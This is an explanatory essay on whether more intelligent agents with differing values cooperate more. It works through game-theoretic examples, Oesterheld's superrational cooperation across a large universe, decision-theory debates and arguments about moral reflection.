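# Does greater intelligence make agents with different values cooperate more?

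## What would it mean for intelligence to improve cooperation?

Agents who want different things can often all gain from a compromise but often fail to reach one. Game theorists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence have long studied why. Some also ask whether more intelligent agents would fail less often.

Suppose two sisters inherit a stretch of river land, half of it marsh and half dry ground. One wants to grow wheat, and the other wants a breeding ground for wading birds. If they split both the marsh and the dry ground evenly, each gets land she has little use for. If the first sister takes all the dry ground and the second takes all the marsh, both get more of what they want without changing what they value. They may still fail to reach this division because neither thinks of it, each suspects the other will go back on it, or one hopes to win the whole property in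 court.

A cleverer sister might think of the division by marsh and field, but she might also hire a better lawyer to use against her sister. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper on compromise between agents too far apart ever to meet, Oesterheld expects our descendants to be smarter than we are and therefore better at finding out how to benefit others who cooperate. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) want researchers to build machines with the skills that cooperation needs, but they warn that some of these skills are closely related to the skills of coercion, and that a group can use them to shut others out.

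### Ability and goals

Intelligence here means the ability to reach one's goals across many situations, which is close to the definition that Legg and Hutter (2005) drew from common views of the subject in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*. Experimenters measure it with a reasoning-test score for people and a general capability score for AI models. By this definition, a more intelligent agent reaches its own goals more often, but it is an open question whether the agents around it also reach theirs more often.

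Some researchers include cooperation in their definition of intelligence. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends Legg and Hutter's definition to "cooperative intelligence", and measures it in settings where an agent does well if and only if it takes up chances for mutual gain. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but it cannot show that intelligence leads to cooperation, because agents must cooperate to score well.

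Two agents differ in values when they rank the same outcomes differently because they care about different things. If the sisters disagree about whether the dry ground floods, they differ in belief, and a survey can settle the question, but it won't change how much each cares about wheat or birds. Agents cooperate when they act so that each does better, by her own values, than if they had all acted alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Replacing the straight fence with a division by marsh and field is a Pareto improvement for the sisters, though it might not be if we also count a neighbour who preferred the old view.

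Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* against assuming that very intelligent agents would come to want the same things and so have little left to compromise about. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superb planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

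A moral realist can object that there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will act on them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and that an agent could have all of this but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he can still be flawless at planning.

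The reply works, partly because it defines intelligence narrowly, but it establishes less than people sometimes take from it. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. The same is true of the narrower version Armstrong defends in *General Purpose Intelligence*, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Oesterheld accepts that values and skill in decision-making are independent in principle, but adds that they may still correlate in practice. So we can't infer shared values from intelligence alone, but it remains empirically possible that reflective agents' values tend to move closer together.

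Oesterheld also gives an example in which cooperation is not good. Twenty sadists play a game where the reward is time spent torturing a victim, and each can either take a reward for himself or give the others a larger total reward. If they all cooperate, every sadist gets more of what he wants. They have cooperated perfectly by the definition used here, but the victims are worse off.

### Two games

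Two small games show how agents can miss a gain that is open to both. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. Its usual story involves two suspects and a prosecutor, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) offers another that brings out the difference in what the players want. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a cap or give it away. Let the cap a player starts with be worth 1 to that player, the other cap 2, and both together 3. The payoffs, Bill's first, are then:

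| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. He does better by keeping whatever she does, and the same is true for her. Keeping is usually called defecting. So both keep and get 1 each, although both would prefer to exchange and get 2 each.

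A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. If both players are cooperating, either one can gain a point by switching to defection.

Each number in the table only has to reflect how one player ranks the outcomes, so the argument doesn't require the players to be selfish or Bill's satisfaction to be comparable with Rose's. The same table could describe a charity and a mining company. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better, and a more intelligent player will see it sooner. Some decision theorists, including Oesterheld, dispute that defecting is better when the players reason so similarly that one's choice is evidence of the other's. Outside that case, intelligence doesn't help Bill and Rose cooperate unless it lets them change the game,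 for instance by making a binding promise.

The battle of the sexes presents a different difficulty. Both players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. Two towns, Easton and Weston, hold a joint market that draws a crowd only if both set up in the same square, and each would rather use its own. The payoffs below are those that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used in a laboratory, with Easton's first:

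| | Weston goes to Easton's square | Weston goes to its own square |
|---|---|---|
| **Easton goes to its own square** | 48, 25 | 0, 0 |
| **Easton goes to Weston's square** | 0, 0 | 25, 48 |

Meeting in either square is a Nash equilibrium because a town that moved away alone would get nothing. Once the towns have settled on a square, neither is tempted to betray the other. The difficulty is choosing the square, since each town has a reason to hold out for a different one.

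In another equilibrium, both towns choose at random. Each goes to its own square with probability 48/73, or about 66 per cent, so that neither can gain by changing its odds. They then meet only about 45 per cent of the time, and each can expect a payoff of about 16, which is less than the 25 a town would get by agreeing to the other's square every time. So both towns can play a best response to each other and still do worse than if either had given way.

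### Why repetition helps

Most dealings between people, firms and states happen more than once, and a player can then reward or punish today's conduct tomorrow. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, and suppose that each player follows a strategy known as Grim: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. After every round there is a chance δ of another. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 2/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects at once gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when

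δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

Defecting gains one point now and loses one point in every round that follows. When the chance of another round is one half, a player can expect one more round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain. If the chance is higher, fear of punishment is enough to sustain cooperation, even without trust or goodwill. This requires players to care about what happens to them later, but *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that some AI agents may attach no particular importance to the reputation of their future continuations.

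Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players defect in every round, neither gains by changing alone, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium however likely the next round is. A player who is unsure of the partner also risks getting 0 by cooperating alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give a stricter test for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect. For the payoffs here, it raises the required chance of another round from 1/2 to 2/3. They also pooled data from 15 experimental papers. Even where an equilibrium could support cooperation, people opened with it only about 49 per cent of the time by their seventh repeated game, compared with 14 per cent where none could.

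Repetition also helps the two towns, because they can take turns and average 36.5 each per market. Proto and colleagues note that this is demanding for players who cannot talk. Someone has to think of alternating, convey the idea through moves alone, and settle who goes first. The natural way is to choose at random until the two happen to meet, and then alternate.

### Who becomes smarter, and what changes

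"Greater intelligence improves cooperation" can mean that cooperation improves when one agent becomes smarter while the others stay the same, when all of them become smarter, or when the gap between them widens. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

If only Easton becomes smarter, it may discover taking turns and teach Weston the pattern, or it may just as well find a way to look immovable, so that Weston gives in and Easton collects 48 every time. If both towns become smarter, both can see the merits of taking turns and the advantage of being the first to look immovable. A widening gap in intelligence can also change the payoffs themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, punishment deters the stronger player only if mutual defection hurts it. If that player becomes so capable that mutual defection brings it 1.9 instead of 1, Grim deters it only when the chance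 of another round is at least 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. If mutual defection brings it 2 or more, Grim cannot deter it, however likely another round is.

One agent's improvement can also narrow the gap in intelligence, if the weaker agent is catching up. Experimenters can separate some of these cases by choosing who is paired with whom. Proto and colleagues ran sessions that paired high scorers on a reasoning test only with each other, and low scorers only with each other, which bears on what happens when everyone is smarter. The researchers also ran mixed sessions, which let us compare people who had cleverer partners with people who had less clever ones.

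What the added intelligence does matters just as much. An agent may become better at finding a mutually better outcome, as when someone thinks of dividing the land by marsh and field. It may become better at securing that outcome once everyone can see it, which is what Bill and Rose need. Or it may come to want the outcome more, or less, than before. The skills Dafoe and colleagues list mostly serve the first two purposes. Understanding other agents and communicating with them help an agent find the outcome, while commitments and institutions help secure it. Proto and colleagues add that securing it also requires carrying out one's own strategy without slips. They suspect that less intelligent players sometimes know the rule they mean to follow but fail to apply it.

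Orthogonality matters for whether an agent wants to cooperate. More ability does not by itself give an agent a reason to prefer the joint outcome to what it could get alone, and it may improve what the agent could get alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates competence from willingness in experiments with language models, and reports that some models understood a task and still did not help, though they would have lost nothing by helping. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software together, treats as an open question whether strong individual ability carries over into effective cooperation.

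### Money and values

Most experiments on this subject pay every player in the same kind of reward. Proto and colleagues' subjects earned about 20 pounds each, and the tests that Dal Bó and Fréchette review are based on the assumption that players care about the money they take home. Such players have conflicting interests because each wants the money for themselves, but they need not differ in values, since they may want it for much the same reasons.

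This makes no difference to the mathematics. The threshold of 1/2 holds for any two players to whom the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, each on their own scale, whether they care about money or wading birds. The sizes of the payoffs matter, not only their order, because a player weighs a gain now against losses later. But the difference does matter when applying the results. A player in a money game already knows what the partner wants, whereas agents with unfamiliar values must find out and may get it wrong. People also tend to feel some sympathy for a stranger who wants to take home 20 pounds, but they may feel none for someone whose goal seems pointless or repugnant to them, so cooperation that depended on sympathy in the laboratory could disappear outside it.

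Different values can also make agreement easier. The sisters gain from their division because one has no use for marsh and the other has no use for wheat fields. If both had wanted wheat fields, every acre one sister gained would have been an acre the other lost. Experiments with money could therefore understate the chances of compromise between agents with different values as easily as overstate them.

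*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* expects agents to cooperate more readily when their preferences agree more. It also notes that AI agents that are largely duplicates of one another may cooperate because similar minds easily guess each other's moves, or because they see their interests as aligned. It is hard to determine which explanation is right from an experiment in which a model plays only against copies of itself.

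## Why might smarter agents do more for those with other values?

People may help those whose values they don't share in order to get something in return. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Oesterheld quotes, finds it wasteful that some charities campaign for gun control while others campaign against it. Suppose each side raises $1 million and their campaigns cancel out. If each side instead gave $800,000 of its money to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries, the balance on guns would stay the same and the shared cause would get $1.6 million. Ord calls this moral trade. Intelligence helps people think of such trades and work out fair terms. For example, if one side's campaign wins more votes per dollar, that side would lose influence over gun policy by matching the other's withdrawal dollar for dollar.

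Agents also need something to gain from trade. Oesterheld imagines a queen who cares only about making paperclips and a king who cares only about making staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one spends on the other's goal can't be used for their own, so they have no reason to trade. He thinks such cases are rare, since most resources suit some goals better than others.

Trade gives an agent a reason to help only those who will notice the help and can repay it. It also gives the agent a reason to pretend to cooperate if it can get the credit without doing the work. A smarter agent may find more good deals, but may also get away with more pretence. Oesterheld's larger argument is meant to give agents a reason to help even when nobody can observe or repay the help.

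### Choosing alongside people who reason alike

The argument starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people each get a letter and must reply with C or D, without consulting one another. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while replying D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. Everyone gets $38 if all reply C, but only $5 if all reply D. Yet each player earns $5 more by replying D, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players.

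Now suppose that the other nineteen are exact copies of the first player, in the same situation. She cannot cause them to do anything, but they will decide whatever she decides. If she chooses C, she will get 38 dollars; otherwise, she will get 5. Hofstadter thought this reasoning also held for people who are not copies but reason in the same way, and he called it superrationality. Oesterheld explains that "super" here means inclusive, as in "superorganism", though the word may suggest exceptional intelligence.

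Whether the player should reply C depends on how she ought to weigh her options. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues set out the two main views in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. On both, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the action would cause the outcome. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the action, whether or not the action causes it.

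In the letter game, let q be the chance that another player replies C if our player does, and r the chance that the other replies C if ours replies D. By the evidential calculation, C is worth 38q dollars and D is worth 5 + 38r, so C is better when

q − r > 5/38, or about 0.13.

The players can therefore be much less alike than copies. The causal calculation assumes that her letter has no effect on anyone else's, so q and r don't affect the comparison and D is better by 5 dollars.

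Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on twenty friends and colleagues. He expected most of them to cooperate, but only six did. Some of the six had reasons other than his, including one who said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he defected because he could not see how his choice would affect anyone else's. The trial was small and informal, but it suggests that thoughtful people do not readily arrive at superrationality on their own.

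### From twenty letters to a large universe

Oesterheld does not think this reasoning matters much between people on Earth. They usually deal with each other repeatedly, so they can cooperate through reward and punishment. They also tend to have other evidence about what their partners will do, so their own choice adds little evidence. He instead applies the idea to agents too far apart to interact. Several theories in physics imply that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to hold a huge number of intelligent beings, and some of them presumably think about such problems much as we do.

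He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who also care about art, science and friendship. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of interesting things and misery, and could relieve much of the misery while losing little of the art. If the two reason alike, her decision to help agents with other values is evidence that the second person will do the same. By her own values, she can therefore expect to gain more than she gives up.

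This works only if the two agents reason alike but want different things. If only agents with the same values reasoned alike, they would have little to offer each other. Oesterheld expects the combination to be common, since he thinks skill in decision-making is largely independent of values. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, but their values differ considerably. Each agent must also care about what happens far away. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and could not live under our physical laws, so nobody here could do anything for them.

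Unlike trade, superrational cooperation can include helping agents who could never do anything for the helper. Her help is evidence that others will help her even though she can do nothing for them. If she looks for ways to appear helpful without giving anything up, she gains evidence that similar agents are doing the same to her. But she can safely exclude agents who do not cooperate superrationally, because the agents whose choices matter to her all know that this rule won't exclude them. Oesterheld accepts that this leaves out young children, animals and most philosophers, though he cares about them for other reasons. Even if his argument succeeds, it gives smart agents a reason to help only some agents with different values.

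### The compromise they would have to share

Agents who want to cooperate in this way still have to decide how much weight to give each other's values. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of what each of them wants:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ measures how good an outcome is by the first agent's values, λ₁ is the weight those values get, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum like this one if the agents and the compromise all rank gambles by expected utility, and the compromise ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every agent does.

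The agents also need to use the same weights. Suppose two agents can each make either 10 units of what they value or 15 of what the other values. If each gives its own values double weight, it counts its own 10 as 20, which is more than 15, so both keep to their own goals and get 10. With equal weights, both help and get 15. Using a formal model, Treutlein (2023) finds in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome.

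The weights are harder to choose, because utility has no natural unit. Someone who likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla can score the two flavours 4 and 1, or 400 and 100. They would make the same choices either way, but the second set of scores would count a hundred times as much when added to other people's. We could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, but Oesterheld finds that this also favours some agents. Suppose one agent cares mostly about an outcome that is hardly ever attainable, and another rates every state of the world as either good or bad. Most decisions could move the second agent's score from 0 to 1 but the first's by only a tiny amount, so the compromise would nearly always serve the second.

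Oesterheld prefers to weight agents' values so that everyone expects the same gain from cooperating, probably adjusted for the resources each brings. A millionaire who pooled her wealth with a beggar on equal terms would lose by it, so she would have no reason to join. This weighting is closer to a bargain than to impartial concern for others. Oesterheld acknowledges that it counts a billionaire's interests for far more than a beggar's, which most people would consider unethical.

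Some situations have no weights that work for everyone. Oesterheld describes three people who can send each other cake but cannot talk:

| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Cakes owned | Value of cakes owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 |
| **Second player** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| **Third player** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

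They could all do better. If the first player got one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second one strawberry and the third two vanilla, they would have 5, 4 and 2. But maximising a weighted sum gives each flavour entirely to whoever values it most after weighting. There are only two flavours, so one of the three players gets nothing unless there is a tie, and a tie doesn't determine how to divide the cake.

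Treutlein treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. He argues against making this choice indirectly by choosing a scale for utility. He suggests that agents who cannot talk might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without agreement. This solution might stand out enough for each agent to expect the others to pick it. Greater intelligence could help agents see that they need a common compromise, but it may not lead them to the same one if several seem reasonable.

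### What greater intelligence adds

Oesterheld predicts that our smarter descendants will be better at helping fellow cooperators. He makes this prediction while recommending that we ensure they cooperate superrationally, so he claims that intelligence makes cooperators more effective without assuming that it will make them cooperate.

The two effects are easier to tell apart with numbers. As an illustration, suppose each of two agents can make 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. An agent who chooses to help raises the probability that the other helps by c, in the evidential sense. A helper identifies the other's values correctly with probability p, and otherwise makes something the other has no use for. By helping, an agent gives up 10 units and can expect an extra 30 × c × p in return, so helping pays when

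c × p > 1/3.

This extends Oesterheld's formula for agents who know each other's values. In his example, two agents have an 80 per cent chance of making the same choice, so c is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Helping is then worthwhile if the other agent gains more than 5/3 times what the helper gives up.

Suppose c is 0.6 and p is 0.5. Their product is 0.30, just too low for helping to be worthwhile. If both agents get better at working out what others want and p rises to 0.8, the product is 0.48 and helping is worthwhile. But if the agents get smarter in different ways and their reasoning comes to have less in common, c might fall to 0.4. The product would then be 0.32, and helping would not be worthwhile even though the agents understand each other better. If p is below 1/3, helping is not worthwhile even when c is 1.

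Intelligence plausibly raises p, since agents find out what others want through evidence and inference. Its effect on c is less clear. Intelligent agents might converge on the same correct decision theory, which would raise c. They might also converge on causal decision theory and give c no weight. Or they might find more and more considerations that apply only to their own case.

The effect also depends on which agents become smarter. When an agent gets better at understanding others, the immediate benefit goes to those it helps. What it gets back depends on how well they understand it. If only one of two agents improves, it can help the other more effectively but has no more reason to do so, unless its own improvement is evidence that the other has improved too.

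Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He thinks ensuring that future AI systems reason with the right decision theory may be one of the most effective things people could do. Such a system could work out the compromise and correct our mistakes about it. If it discovered that there were no other agents, it could stop spending resources on them. But he thinks people would still need to give it good values, since the compromise depends on what each participant originally wanted.

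### When only one side cooperates

An agent who accepts all this may still have to deal with neighbours who do not. Oesterheld takes a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's exchange of caps. He supposes that player 1 adopts superrational cooperation and player 2 has never heard of it. If both players' values are equally common in the universe, player 1 will act as though player 2's payoff counted as much as his own. For him, each outcome is now worth the sum of the two original payoffs, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. With player 1's first:

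| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

Player 1 now does better by cooperating, whatever player 2 does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if player 2 defects. Player 2 still does better by defecting, so if they play once, player 2 gets the largest payoff in the original game and player 1 gets the smallest by his original values. Player 1 accepts this because he expects agents elsewhere to make similar sacrifices for values like his.

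Oesterheld warns that if the game repeats and player 1 always cooperates, player 2 has an incentive to keep defecting. Player 1 prefers mutual cooperation (worth 4 to him) to cooperating alone (worth 3), so he may do better to punish defection to some extent. Player 2's payoffs have not changed, so the threat of permanent defection would still deter her if the chance of another round is at least one half. But while she keeps defecting, player 1 now gets 2 a round by punishing her and 3 by cooperating. If she understands how he thinks, she may doubt that he will carry out the threat. Oesterheld notes that game theorists have hardly studied this game and leaves open which strategy is best.

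A third party who accepts Oesterheld's argument would also have a reason to intervene. If she values both players' payoffs equally, each extra act of cooperation adds one unit, so she would try to persuade both to cooperate even if she has no stake in their dispute. He therefore recommends promoting ordinary cooperation between people and, for related reasons, encouraging moral reflection.

Oesterheld also asks whether superrational agents should make others more capable. People usually do this either because they value others' ability to pursue their goals for its own sake, or because they share those goals. Superrational cooperation extends the second reason, because I may want you to succeed at something I do not care about if enough superrational agents elsewhere do care about it. But this gives me more reason to help people whose values are typical of those agents, and some ways of empowering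 people, such as transferring power from a dictator to the public, only redistribute resources. Oesterheld makes no general case for making agents with other values more powerful. He doubts that increasing capabilities will often be one of the best things to do, though it might be worthwhile where it takes little effort, as with sharing knowledge.

### How strong are the correlations?

The argument depends on there being agents with different values whose choices are evidence about each other. Most agents in the universe have probably never considered the idea. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents are not correlated with us at all in this respect, but he argues that the rest can be enough. If my cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, I can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

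Large numbers affect both sides of the calculation, however. Go back to the choice between 10 units for one's own values and 30 for another's, and suppose that many agents hold each set of values. If I decide to help the other side, this is evidence that agents who share my values will do the same, and each who does gives up 10 units of what we both want. Let c₁ be how much my helping raises the chance that an agent with my values helps the other side, and c₂ how much it raises the chance that an agent with the other values helps mine. If the two groups are equally large and very numerous, my own 10 units hardly matter, and helping pays when

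3 × p × c₂ > c₁.

If the two correlations are equally strong, they cancel out, and helping is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1/3, however weak they are. But if my choice correlates four times as strongly with the choices of agents who share my values as with the choices of those who don't, helping is not worthwhile even when p is 1.

The argument depends on how often agents who reason alike also share values. Oesterheld is sceptical that our decisions correlate only with those of close copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values, because agents with all kinds of goals and ways of judging evidence can follow the same decision theory. But he says it is hard to draw firm conclusions without an agreed theory of such correlations.

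Some agents might even be more likely to defect when you cooperate. Oesterheld finds this implausible, because learning that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise your estimate of how many others do. The average covariance between pairs of agents, which measures how far their choices move together, also has a lower limit. When each of n agents either cooperates or defects, it can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero for large n. But this holds for the average agent, and someone with unusual values or habits of thought may not be average.

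The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on multiverse-wide superrationality that describes itself as highly speculative, raises a more practical difficulty. Potential cooperators differ in their knowledge, resources and biases, and in how common their values are. They may still face the same abstract problem of choosing a general rule that would benefit everyone if all followed it, but it is easy to choose a rule for reasons that apply only to oneself. Suppose people with popular values decide, because it suits them, that it is good enough to support whatever most value systems approve of. People with rare values have no such reason to settle for that rule, so the first group's choice is little evidence about what they will do. The post calls this "superrationalizing". A more intelligent agent might be better at noticing when it does this, or better at finding respectable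 reasons for the rule it already wanted.

The evidence from people is inconclusive. Oesterheld cites a study by Fischer (2009) in which people who thought their partner was likely to choose as they did were also more likely to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They may have reasoned superrationally, or they may have decided to cooperate first and then assumed that others would too. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that most people lack strong superrational intuitions in everyday life. An experiment could not settle which decision theory is right, because if someone cooperates with a copy of herself and profits, a causal decision theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she would have made more by defecting.

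### Can causal decision theorists accept it?

Many of the philosophers who have thought hardest about such problems reject the evidential reasoning. MacAskill, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the dispute with two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses or none. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put ten doses in box B only if she expected you to take it alone. The causal view is that you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in box B and box A adds a dose. The evidential view is that you should take only box B, because you can then expect 9.9 doses, compared with 1.1 if you take both.

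This is a version of Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in the original problem and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. This counts against assuming that better reasoners will come to accept superrationality, though the specialists may be wrong.

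A causal decision theorist has reason to cooperate with some copies of herself. Suppose she learns that she will play the letter game tomorrow against copies of herself made overnight. If she can bind herself today to reply C, she will cause every copy to reply C too, so by her own theory she should bind herself. This reasoning doesn't extend to agents who already exist in distant places, because nothing she does now can influence them. Oesterheld adds that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, near-copies of each of us are constantly being created, so a causal decision theorist might have reason to cooperate with those created after she commits herself. At first, though, these copies would share nearly all of her values.

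Another argument, from MacAskill and colleagues, is that even an agent who is almost sure of causal decision theory should often act on the evidential view, because far more may be at stake if that view is right. Say she is 99 per cent confident in causal decision theory. Taking both boxes gains her one dose on the causal view, which she weights by 0.99. Taking only box B gains her 8.8 doses on the evidential view, which she weights by 0.01 to get 0.088. So with one pair of boxes she should take both. But if other agents face the same problem and her choice is evidence about theirs, only the evidential stakes grow. They need to grow by a factor of 11.25 to match the causal stakes. If each of the others is just 1 per cent more likely to take only box B given that she does, 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think the future could easily contain that many, and cite Bostrom's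 estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives.

The argument has several weak points, most of which MacAskill and colleagues discuss. It assumes that rational agents hedge between decision theories. But if we are unsure which theory is right, we should presumably also be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Another problem is that in an infinite universe, infinitely many doses might go to patients whichever choice the agent makes. To rank one choice above the other, MacAskill and colleagues have to adopt a way of comparing infinite totals that conflicts with other plausible principles.

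A further problem is that the argument is addressed to altruists, and the correlated agents in the example all save lives, which the chooser already wants. It would give Hofstadter's players no comparable reason to reply C, because they care only about their own bank balances. Correlation with an agent whose values are opposed can even reduce what a chooser gains. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a chooser who gives her winnings to charity and has an evil twin. The twin faces the same boxes with half the money, always makes the same choice, and gives the proceeds to a cause that undoes the charity's work. On the evidential view, this halves what the chooser gains by taking one box, from $9,600 to $4,800. Correlation therefore gives an agent a reason to help another with different values only if, when the first helps, the other is more likely to do something the first values.

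### Can anyone know what distant agents want?

That brings the argument back to p. We have never met these agents, and Yudkowsky has argued that even human values are easy to get wrong. If someone tried to build a good future for us but left out our dislike of boredom, we might end up with one excellent experience repeated forever. Oesterheld agrees that values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates how fragile, since endless repetition of something pleasant would still be far better than a world full of suffering.

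He also points out that a helper doesn't need to match one particular set of values exactly. A near miss will benefit someone else who cooperates if the values of evolved beings are spread fairly evenly over some range, but it may benefit nobody if those values form small clusters with wide gaps between them. He does not know which is the case. For now he suggests concentrating on concerns that many kinds of agents probably share, and leaving the details to descendants who know more. He expects more beings elsewhere to care about fairness and welfare than about any one country or holy book.

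Greater knowledge may not help us benefit agents who are already very capable. Oesterheld imagines civilisations of brilliant mathematicians who value only new and interesting theorems, so a second proof of a known result is worth nothing to them. We might know exactly what they value and still be unable to provide it, because they have probably already found any theorem we could. If intelligence makes everyone better at pursuing their own goals, some of the gains from helping one another could disappear.

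Oesterheld argues that uncertainty about what others value is no reason to pursue only our own values, because we don't know how common ours are in the universe either. People on Earth differ widely, so whatever we care about, other values are probably about as common. This is a fair answer to someone who would give other values no weight, but it doesn't show that we could benefit those values efficiently enough to make up for what we give up.

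CLR doubts that people can work out the details accurately enough to gain anything. The best action for each agent depends on who shares its priorities and on what it is unusually well placed to do. If everyone does things that are merely positive for the compromise, some values may lose out, because their holders give up resources while hardly anyone looks for the rare chances to help them in return. CLR therefore favours simple rules over calculating the full compromise function. One such rule is to help other cooperators' values when a small sacrifice does them considerable good, and to avoid harming them for a small gain.

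Researchers have continued to work on these problems, now usually under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds". CLR's *Overview* of the subject includes the 2023 pieces "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?", which is about c, and "Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?", which is closer to p. CLR says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

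## Does moral reflection bring people with different values closer?

Reflection could change a disagreement in two ways. Suppose the sisters who inherited the river land each spend a year thinking about what matters to them. The one who wanted wheat may come to care about wading birds, as her sister does. Their values would then be closer, and they would have less to bargain over. Or she may still not care about birds, but decide that her sister's wish deserves a fair share of what the land can provide. Their values would then differ as much as before, but they would be more likely to agree on a division.

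Reflection may also correct someone's belief, for example about whether a field floods, without changing their values. To an observer, this can look like a change of values.

### Can reasoning widen concern?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to extend people's concern to others. In his account, humans first cared about relatives and about neighbours who could return a favour. But once people have to defend their conduct to a group, "it benefits me" persuades nobody, so they look for reasons that every member could accept. Those reasons usually apply to people outside the group too. If my pain doesn't count for more just because it is mine, it is hard to see why my neighbour's should count for more than a stranger's just because he lives nearby. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant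 to go.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the long run and that better abstract reasoning is one of the causes. If he is right, intelligence has made people more considerate of those outside their own group.

Singer's argument is strongest for someone who already wants to give reasons that others can accept. A person may notice that he has as little justification for favouring himself over his neighbours as for favouring his neighbours over strangers. He can restore consistency by deciding that neither preference needs justification. Bostrom's planner, which cares only about counting grains of sand, may never have felt a need to justify itself.

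Wider concern doesn't always produce agreement either. Oesterheld observes that values such as loyalty and respect for authority usually attach to a particular nation or religion. Patriots of rival countries both value loyalty, but each may want the other's country to lose. If both came to care about all people equally, this source of conflict would disappear, but they could still disagree about what is good for people. Oesterheld notes that a progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian thinks it is unfair to redistribute wealth.

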